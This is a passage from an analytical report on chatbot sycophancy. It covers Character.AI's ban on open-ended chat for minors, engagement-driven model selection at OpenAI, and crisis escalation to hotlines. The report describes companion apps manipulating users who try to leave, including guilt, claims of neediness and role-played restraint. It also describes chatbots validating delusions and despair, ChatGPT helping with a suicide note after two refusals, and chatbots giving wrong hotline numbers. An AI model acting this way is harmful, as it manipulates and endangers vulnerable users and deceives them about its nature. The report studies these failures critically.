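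Parental controls would also leave the model's tendency to agree in place, but their defenders can reply that supervision prevents harm whatever is wrong with the model. A mother who learns that her son is suicidal can stay with him and call a doctor without knowing why ChatGPT answered him badly. This is an advantage over retraining, which helps only if the developer has correctly identified what to fix.

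Parental alerts help only if the parent finds out in time. By the time a conversation triggers an alert, ChatGPT may have been validating the child's hopelessness for weeks. A parent who trusts the alerts may also assume that no alert means all is well and ask fewer questions, which would leave the child with less supervision than before.

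## Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by 25 November. This was more drastic than OpenAI's parental controls, which let teenagers keep talking to ChatGPT and rely on an adult to step in when something goes wrong.

### What users did on Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded the company behind Character.AI in 2021. Users create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. Some characters are celebrities or cartoon figures, while others present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

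A conversation with a character has no fixed subject or end. Much of it is role-play, where going along with the other person is part of the game. If a boy tells a chatbot playing a wizard that a voice is calling him into the forest, a chatbot that plays the part well will tell him to follow it. That reply is harmless if the boy is playing, but it is a validation failure if he really hears a voice.

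Character.AI says users know its chats are fiction. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *After Suicides, Lawsuits, and a Jeffrey Epstein Chatbot, Character.AI Is Banning Kids*, that every chat has a prominent disclaimer that the character is not a real person. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that characters can undo the disclaimer by claiming to be real. Several families had also sued the company by October 2025, including the family of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14.

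### How the company closed the chat

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, also cited the unpredictability of long conversations, according to a Mashable report carried by ccstartup.

The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It began removing open-ended chat in the United States on 24 November and then in other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Minors could still read their old conversations.

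To identify minors, Character.AI built a model that estimates age from the type of characters a person chooses and other data from the site and third parties, according to a Verge report reproduced in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company also planned to use outside services such as Persona, and face recognition or government ID where those weren't enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

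Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with tools for making videos and a format called Stories. In Stories, a player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software generate one, and makes choices that steer the plot, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*.

### A safeguard that needs no diagnosis

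Unlike most safeguards against validation failures, ending open-ended chat for minors doesn't depend on identifying the right cause. A 15-year-old who can't open a conversation gets no sycophantic reply, whether the sycophancy would have come from user ratings, a warm style or three months of accumulated role-play.

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o needed no diagnosis either, but it left people talking to an older model.

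Stories is a different kind of replacement because users say much less in it that a model could agree with. A girl who thinks her family would be better off without her could put that into a story's premise, but she couldn't then discuss it at length with a sympathetic character. Kentucky alleges that Stories has shown minors explicit and romantic relationships and violence. That would be a serious failure of content filtering, but a different problem from affirming a user's delusion or despair.

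Safety advocates quoted in YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) called the move to Stories "an admission" about the company's product. The company at least conceded that it could not make open-ended chat safe enough for teenagers in the time it had. The move doesn't show which part of the chat was at fault, and a company facing lawsuits has reasons to withdraw even a product it thinks is safe.

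Banning open-ended chat without diagnosing why some conversations do harm also ends the good ones. If one in 200 teenage conversations did harm, the ban would stop 199 others to prevent it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm is and how much teenagers got from the other conversations. Anand told the New York Times that "for teen users, chatbots are not the way for entertainment", as quoted in aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

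### Minors who got through

Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, six weeks after the deadline, alleging that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a fake birthdate. As evidence, the state cites a CBS *60 Minutes* report broadcast on 7 December 2025. The programme's researchers logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide help message to continue a chat. The company declined an interview for the programme but reportedly said it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

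The test is weaker evidence than it first appears. The complaint dates it only to after the October announcement, and minors could still chat until 25 November, so the test may have taken place before the cutoff. A short visit also can't test a system that estimates age from the characters a person chooses, because a new user has chosen hardly any. For the same reason, a teenager with a new account may be able to chat for some time before the system identifies them as a minor. It may never identify a teenager who chooses the same characters as an adult.

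In October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general told a court that the restriction covers only users whom Character.AI correctly identifies as minors, and that users can circumvent it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). According to their notice, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which over 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. Because the company had relied on declared ages, the attorneys general think it probably classed a significant amount of minors' data as adult.

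This evidence doesn't establish an error rate. The complaint and the notice are both arguments by officials in disputes with the company, and neither includes a count of minors still chatting. The safest conclusion is that some minors got through, and that nobody outside the company can say whether they were a small or large share.

### Where the excluded teenagers went

A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can download another companion app right away. According to techyes, Anand said earlier restrictions had already sent some minors to less safe platforms. This is one executive's account, and he gave no figures. But he was defending a stricter limit when he said it, so he wasn't using it to argue for keeping the chat open.

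The share of teenagers who move could badly understate how much of the harm moves with them. Suppose the ban excludes 1,000 minors, and 100 of them are so attached to their characters that they account for 60% of the harm. If 80% of those 100 find another app, but only 20% of the other 900 do, then 260 teenagers have moved and 740 have stopped. The ban looks like a success for three quarters of them. Yet the ones who moved account for 56% of the harm:

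0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

If the new apps are as risky as Character.AI, the ban prevents 44% of the harm. If they are more than about 1.8 times as risky (1 ÷ 0.56), the ban increases total harm. These figures are invented and assume that harm stays in proportion to how attached people were before, but they show why counting departed accounts would be a poor way to evaluate the ban.

Character.AI closed the chat to minors in the United States before it did so in other countries. During the gap, researchers could have asked teenagers in the United States and elsewhere about loneliness, use of other chatbots and thoughts of self-harm, and compared their answers. The gap may have been too short to find much, but the comparison would have been far more informative than the reactions reported in the press.

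Those reactions included a backlash. The company apologised to its teenage users but kept to its decision, according to ccstartup. Forum posts can look alike whether a teenager is angry about losing a pastime or grieving for a companion, so the backlash is weak evidence of how many were in real distress.

Some teenagers probably relied on open-ended chat for support. In a Common Sense Media survey reported by K-12 Dive, a third of teenagers said they had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes friendship, emotional support and role-play. For a teenager with nobody else to confide in, the end of the chat could come at a very bad moment. The shrinking daily limit gave users a few weeks to adjust, which was kinder than a sudden cut-off. Access to old conversations may comfort some of them, but a boy whose wizard character told him the voice he heard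 was real can also reread that message.

Defenders of the ban can reply that the support was never reliable. Kentucky alleges that unqualified characters calling themselves psychologists and therapists gave minors mental health advice. I find this persuasive about the therapist characters but less so about the rest, because a character acting as a friend can be of some use to a lonely 16-year-old without professional qualifications.

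### Age checks and the sale of the company

Because a company has to assess every user to exclude minors, Character.AI ran both new and existing users through its age model. An adult misclassified as a minor might have to submit a face scan or an ID to keep chatting with its characters. People who use such a service for its privacy have an obvious reason to object.

The objection became more concrete when Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026 and looked for a buyer. The teen ban should not be blamed for the bankruptcy. The company said in its court papers that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

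The auction offered buyers years of intimate conversations. An early bid of $10 million set no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, and attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan. On 2 December the company chose the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, at a price of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will continue to run the platform and will receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

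That promise covers only the minors whom the age-assurance system identifies. A 15-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult keeps access to open-ended chat, and his conversations go to the new owner with those from adult accounts. Better age checks would therefore protect minors' privacy, but they would require collecting more data about everyone else. The attorneys general accept that trade-off, since they asked for both a privacy programme and age checks that don't rely only on declared birthdates.

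The attorneys general pointed out that the ban is voluntary and that a purchaser could reverse it. They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats, but the draft contract given to bidders omitted all nine of their conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Smirks and Pangs has committed to high safety standards in general, but the sale announcement contains no specific promise to keep open-ended chat closed to minors.

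The family lawsuits no longer put much pressure on Character.AI to keep open-ended chat closed to minors. The company settled several of them earlier in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Because of the settlements, no trial in those cases tested whether the chatbot characters had caused the deaths.

### Whether others adopted the measure

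A legal ban on companion chat for minors would solve two of these problems. A new owner couldn't drop it, and teenagers couldn't get companion chat from a rival that obeys the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI's announcement.

The states that have since legislated mostly chose milder measures than ending open-ended chat for minors. California will set a default limit of two hours a day, the same limit Character.AI started with when it phased out the chat. New York will prohibit certain chatbot behaviours with minors. The new owner could reopen the chat to teenagers, but it would have to follow rules like these.

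OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT for Teens, which still lets teenagers chat but restricts what the chatbot may say. That makes more sense for ChatGPT, where a teenager may want help with algebra, than for an app whose purpose is companionship. It also requires the restrictions to work, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that they often don't.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a US technology think tank, argues against blanket bans and age verification. It counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards, so that children keep access to useful tools. But designing a targeted safeguard requires knowing which feature of a companion chatbot causes harm. When nobody knows, a ban has an advantage over parental controls because it also covers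 teenagers whose parents have never heard of the app.

### Adults and the characters they still use

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors presupposes that something about these conversations harms them, without specifying what. The ban applies before a model reads any message, and it doesn't require cooperation from parents or teenagers. But it covers only minors whom the company identifies as underage, and only on its own platform.

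The characters stayed much the same for adults. A guide for parents from the telecoms company Vodafone lists text, voice and video chat, group conversations and an automated memory among the features for users over 18. When Character.AI announced the ban, it expected to affect about a tenth of its 20 million users. The rest can still chat with the wizard that sent the boy into the forest.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported this kind of doubt the day after the announcement, including the objection that the incentives behind the design had not changed. In 2026, Character.AI added some protections for its remaining users, including more monitoring of conversations and help finding support for people who express suicidal thoughts, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026).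 These measures may identify a user who mentions suicide, but they would do little for one who happily believes that a character is alive and loves her.

The age limit is also better suited to protecting teenagers from despair than to protecting users from delusions. Psychotic illnesses often begin in the late teens or twenties, and in medical records from a large US centre, chatbots worsened psychosis most often among patients in their first episode. Users covered by the ban get full access again at 18, near the start of the years when they are most likely to need protection.

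## Engagement and retention incentives

A company can train a chatbot on excellent guidance and still release the version that flatters users most. This can happen if it builds several versions and releases the one people return to most often. If people return even slightly more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, the company can end up choosing a flattering version even if nobody wanted one.

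### How choosing between versions favours agreement

Suppose a team builds five candidates for each update. They differ a little in how readily they agree with users, for reasons nobody planned, and the team releases the one with the highest rate of daily return. Animal breeders have a formula for how far a trait shifts when they select for something related to it, and it works here too:

expected rise in agreeableness per update = r × i × σ

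Here σ is the standard deviation of agreeableness among the candidates, r is the correlation between agreeableness and return visits, and i is the typical gap between the best candidate and the average, measured in standard deviations. For five candidates, i is 1.16. With a weak correlation of 0.3, one update raises agreeableness by about 0.35 standard deviations. If the team builds each batch from the last winner, six updates raise it by about 2.1 standard deviations, which would make a typical sixth winner more agreeable than 98% of versions like those in the first batch.

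The example uses an invented correlation and omits opposing pressures, such as a launch test for sycophancy or users who leave because flattery annoys them. OpenAI's April 2025 update did better on return visits, then drew complaints within days.

The comparison can also barely detect changes among the users most at risk. By OpenAI's estimate, about 700 people in a test of a million would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version reinforced their delusions so strongly that all 700 went from returning every other day to returning every day, the average daily return rate would rise by only 0.035 percentage points. An analyst would probably miss this increase, or count it as a small improvement if they noticed it.

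Removing thumbs ratings from training would not end this kind of selection, because the company makes the comparison after training.

### What OpenAI says it counts

In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises for, OpenAI distinguished several measures of use. Each could reward a different harmful pattern.

| Measure | OpenAI's stated position | A harmful pattern it would reward |
|---|---|---|
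| Time spent | Not how it measures success | A man decodes number plates with ChatGPT for four hours a night |
| Daily, weekly or monthly return | Pays attention to it, as a sign of usefulness | A woman opens the app for five minutes each morning and hears that her despair is justified |
| Long-term subscription | Expects people it has helped to subscribe | A user keeps paying because she believes the chatbot loves her |

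OpenAI also says that it does not aim for clicks and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Speaking to the New York Times, spokesperson Hannah Wong defended tracking return visits in almost the same words as the company's statement. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

For most users, returning to ChatGPT is a reasonable sign that they found it useful. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax form has little reason to come back with another question. But a return visit looks the same in the data whether the person found ChatGPT useful or has come to depend on it.

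A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings OpenAI the same revenue for ten messages as for a thousand, and every message adds to the company's computing costs. OpenAI therefore has a reason to prefer short conversations that solve the user's problem. But it also has a reason to make ChatGPT hard to give up, since a subscriber who feels attached to it is less likely to cancel.

### Growth targets inside OpenAI

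In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Replika, an app for creating AI friends, used OpenAI's language model. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI employees disagreed about supplying Replika. Some, including Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky, while others said adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

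In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, said the tracking was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

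In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack said he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A team can meet a goal like that without flattering anyone, for example by making answers faster. The memo is worrying because of the explanation that came with it. If managers believe that a safer chatbot is driving users away, and they have less than three months to win them back, they have an obvious reason to restore what those users miss.

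The pressure continued in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and asked for more speed and reliability, better personalisation and answers to a wider range of questions, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman sounds a code red warning as ChatGPT's lead narrows*. Of these, only personalisation has a clear connection to validation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI had announced looser restrictions, with more "personality" and erotica for adults, around the time of the Code Orange. The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that the growth target led to the decision.

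### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's internal comparisons, but they can test how other chatbots behave when a user is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, users did so 11.5% to 23.2% of the time, and more often in longer conversations.

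The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of 200 conversations per app, each with four exchanges followed by a goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the app's reply to each goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
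| Flourish | 0% | No |

The most common reply was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss or claimed that the chatbot would suffer alone. Some of these replies could themselves be validation failures. For example, "I exist solely for you" would confirm a user's belief that the chatbot is conscious and in love with her.

Advertising doesn't explain the ranking, since Chai showed ads and had a lower rate of manipulative replies than Replika, which didn't show them. All five apps that gave manipulative replies sold premium extras. The sixth, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies and sold no extras, but it was also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Six apps are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

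De Freitas and colleagues infer that the replies are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after only four exchanges. They may not have been designed, since these chatbots imitate human characters and a model could pick up clinginess from fiction. A company that compared versions by how much time users spent on the app would then have a reason to keep it.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people in the United States talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. On average, people who got the neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four manipulative replies also kept people talking, but less.

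Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain either effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered politely, and one told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

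This is direct evidence that use can rise without benefiting the user. However, it covers only the minutes after a goodbye, whereas OpenAI says it watches whether people return. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 |
| Hint at something more to say | 43 |
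| Claim to need the user | 70 |
| Physical restraint, in role-play | 74 |

A company that tracked return visits would probably drop the needy and coercive replies, which a company tracking only time spent might keep. Return visits, the measure OpenAI has chosen, are therefore the better measure. But the hint kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit, so a company using either measure would have no reason to drop it.

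The experiments used a single conversation or an imagined one, and none of them involved a deluded or suicidal user. A claim of need might be more effective on users who have been attached to a chatbot for months than it was on strangers.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman promised to keep the old model for paying customers and to watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

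OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to some subscribers just after admitting that the model could miss signs of delusion. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Subscriptions may weaken the motive to prolong a session, but here they gave OpenAI a reason to keep a riskier model. From late September, the router limited the danger by sending some of these users' messages to a safer model.

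OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it.

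Users began protesting again before GPT-4o was retired. They complained that GPT-5.2 was cold, partly because of guardrails that OpenAI had added to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". For this user, a safeguard that succeeds in reducing emotional reliance makes the product worse. If she leaves, return visits fall, but that figure doesn't show that leaving might be good for her.

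Not everyone who wanted GPT-4o back was in danger. Some used it for fiction. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people may benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but she also warned that some users would grieve its loss as they would the loss of a friend.

Some users tried to rebuild the chatbot on their own computers through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o remained available. Anyone who succeeded would have had the old chatbot without ChatGPT's router or break reminders.

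The retirement is some evidence that OpenAI won't always keep what its most devoted customers want. But OpenAI had little to lose by then, because nearly everyone had moved to newer models, which it had made warmer in response to the same complaints.

### Selectable personalities, adult content and advertising

With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI let users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. People who want a blunt assistant can therefore have one, which a single warm default would not allow. But someone who wants a chatbot to endorse his discovery will tend to pick the most enthusiastic setting, so a test of the default model could miss the conversations where agreement does most harm. The risk is greater if the warmer settings also make the model more agreeable, as warm training did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

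When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". Users have good reasons to dislike both, but someone with a delusion, such as a man who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts, may find a correct answer preachy too.

Altman announced an erotic ChatGPT mode for adults in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice before shelving it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* that the company's advisory board on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the mode, and that one member had warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção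 de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Investors were among those who objected, which shows that financial pressure doesn't always favour more engagement, because a scandal can cost more than a feature earns.

Advertising changes the revenue source. According to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026), Altman said in October 2024 that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company and called them a last resort. OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT little more than a year later. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* listed five more countries for the pilot, including the United Kingdom and Brazil.

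The subscription argument is weaker for users on plans with ads. A free user's extra messages used to only cost OpenAI money, but each one can now bring in money. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* lists the limits OpenAI has set. The company says it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, and leaves Plus and Pro subscriptions free of ads.

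Keeping ads away from conversations about mental health should prevent OpenAI from earning money directly from a message about suicide. It would be less effective for delusions, because software that sorts conversations by topic might classify a man's delusional questions about number plates as questions about cars. The limits also cover time spent but not return visits, and an advertiser can reach someone who comes back every day.

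OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about whether users think ads have corrupted the answers, but it is weak evidence about validation, because people can trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI hasn't said it trains ChatGPT that way, but comparing versions by how much people use them could have a similar effect.

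### What the 2025 safeguards changed about the incentives

OpenAI's changes to its launch process came closest to addressing the incentive. After the April rollback, it promised that behaviour problems could block a release, and in October it announced wider safety tests. In August, it also said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

In the breeding example, a launch test sets a limit on agreeableness. The team can still pick the version that brings the most people back, but only from those within the limit. This could be very effective if the test detects the right behaviour and a bad result stops a launch. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite slightly lower scores on two of these tests, so the limit isn't strict in practice.

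Routing, break reminders, parental controls and the October retraining did not change targets or revenue. OpenAI didn't announce that it would stop tracking return visits, and two months after its August statement it was trying to increase daily use. Only Character.AI deliberately gave up a large group of users, by closing open-ended chat to minors.

OpenAI could exclude people who show signs of distress or heightened attachment from its figures on how often users return. By its own estimates, they make up at most 0.37% of weekly users, so the figures would hardly change. The figures would also still favor much the same chatbot behavior, because many of the remaining users like to hear that they are right. A firm limit on sycophancy would do more to prevent validation failures.

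### Lawsuits, investigations and laws

Lawsuits can change the incentive by making harm expensive. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In one, filed in March, a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman alleges that prolonged use of ChatGPT caused her severe psychiatric harm and that OpenAI and Microsoft rushed it out without adequate safeguards (Redmond, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment on the mental health cases.

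States have put more pressure on companies over chatbot design itself. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to strengthen safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic. OpenAI says the April update was a mistake, which it reversed.

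On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI separately. They allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. An order about how OpenAI chooses between models would address the engagement incentive more directly than a fine, which a fast-growing company might absorb.

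OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with an average that low, a few teenagers could be seriously overusing it. If 99 teenagers spend 13 minutes a day and one spends three hours, the average is 14.7 minutes. The average also measures time spent, which OpenAI says it does not use to measure success.

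The company's defence relies on parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Lawsuits may encourage companies to add such safeguards first, because they are easy to show to a court, while a change to how a company picks its models is harder to see from outside.

OpenAI also said it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That suits OpenAI, but there is a good argument for it, because a company that acts alone to make its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to a rival, as Turley's October message suggested was already happening. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage. Safety measures in private settlements can also spread to other companies. Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, and Levy reports that Meta quickly urged competitors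 to adopt similar ones.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a poor test of what legal pressure can achieve. The company cited legal and regulatory difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but it also said the business was failing anyway.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has so far focused less on engagement. Its 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a 67-page complaint to the commission about companion apps, as well as new state laws. Mills points out that California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets individuals sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

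California's Adam's Law comes closer to addressing the farewell tactics, with a rule against chatbots discouraging minors from taking breaks. The rule would clearly cover a reply that begs a 15-year-old not to leave, but an adult could still receive one. Ambrose objects that many state bills copy approaches from social media, such as age verification and content restrictions. Time limits copied from social media also suit chatbots less well than video feeds, because a chatbot can endorse a suicidal thought in one reply.

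The investigation most relevant to engagement incentives began on 12 June 2026, days after OpenAI filed to go public. New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on advertising, sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). Its records could show whether it still uses return visits to choose between models, and whether a bad result on a sycophancy test has ever stopped it from releasing the model that users returned to most.

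## Connecting users to hotlines, trusted contacts and clinicians

A user in danger may need help from a person more than a better answer from a chatbot. An escalation path is the steps that connect the user to that person. The simplest path shows a phone number on the screen, and the most demanding has a clinician take over the conversation. The table lists six paths, roughly from weakest to strongest.

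| Path | Who acts | Consent | Time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a hotline number | The user, by calling | The user's decision to call | Seconds to show, but the user may never call | The user ignores the number, or it is wrong |
| One-click call or message | The user, by tapping | The user's tap | Seconds | The user dreads the conversation, not the dialling |
| Suggesting a friend or relative | The user, by getting in touch | The user's decision | Minutes to days | The user doesn't want to burden anyone |
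| Alerting a chosen person | The company, then that person | Advance agreement from both people | Up to an hour or so for review, then until the person reads the alert | The user never chose anyone, or the person is asleep |
| Contacting emergency services | The company, then police or an ambulance crew | Possibly none | Depends on finding the user | Responders can't find the user, or visit someone in no danger |
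| Handing over to a clinician | The clinician | The user's agreement to talk | Immediate if a clinician is on duty | No clinician is free |

Hotline numbers, one-click buttons and suggestions to call a friend work only if the user acts on them, so even good advice may not help someone who has decided to tell nobody.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make the chatbot act as a therapist called Harry.

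Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, quoted from the chat record in a 2025 New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*. Around early November 2024, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because it would destroy her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone immediately. She was already seeing a therapist, but she told ChatGPT that she wasn't being truthful with the therapist and didn't plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts.

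ChatGPT also gave Rottenberg a six-step plan that began with professional support and included the 988 crisis line. This reply would have passed a test that counts referrals. NPR could not establish whether Rottenberg contacted 988. Reiley thinks the long list of bullet points was easy to ignore. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, read the record for NPR and noticed a more serious omission. ChatGPT didn't explore why Rottenberg wouldn't confide in her therapist, or help her find a way to do it.

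In December, Rottenberg told her parents that she was suicidal, but she described it as a passing crisis and said they didn't have to worry. Her parents and therapist could have acted on the danger, but they knew less about it than she had told ChatGPT.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have been visible to other people. That is plausible but impossible to check. Reiley also suggests that her daughter may have kept quiet in therapy because she feared being committed to hospital, a fear she could have had without using ChatGPT.

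ChatGPT gave Rottenberg advice that she didn't follow, but according to NPR, it also wrote her suicide note the third time she asked, after refusing twice. Reiley's essay instead says that ChatGPT helped improve a note. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's responses with input from mental health experts. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

### Whether chatbots give the right number

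OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. Chatbots have often got these referrals wrong. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots with messages from a suicidal user, and none responded adequately. According to Scienceline, 24 were intended for mental health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

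Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots tested gave emergency numbers for the United States. Even after the researchers told them the user's location, only just over half could give the correct number. A person in Poland who finally brings herself to call may reach nobody, and she may not try again.

Chatbots have also given American users outdated or wrong hotline numbers. In a study by the research organisation RAND, ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, according to PsyPost. Futurism reporters posed as suicidal customers while using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that the hotline numbers it gave were frequently wrong.

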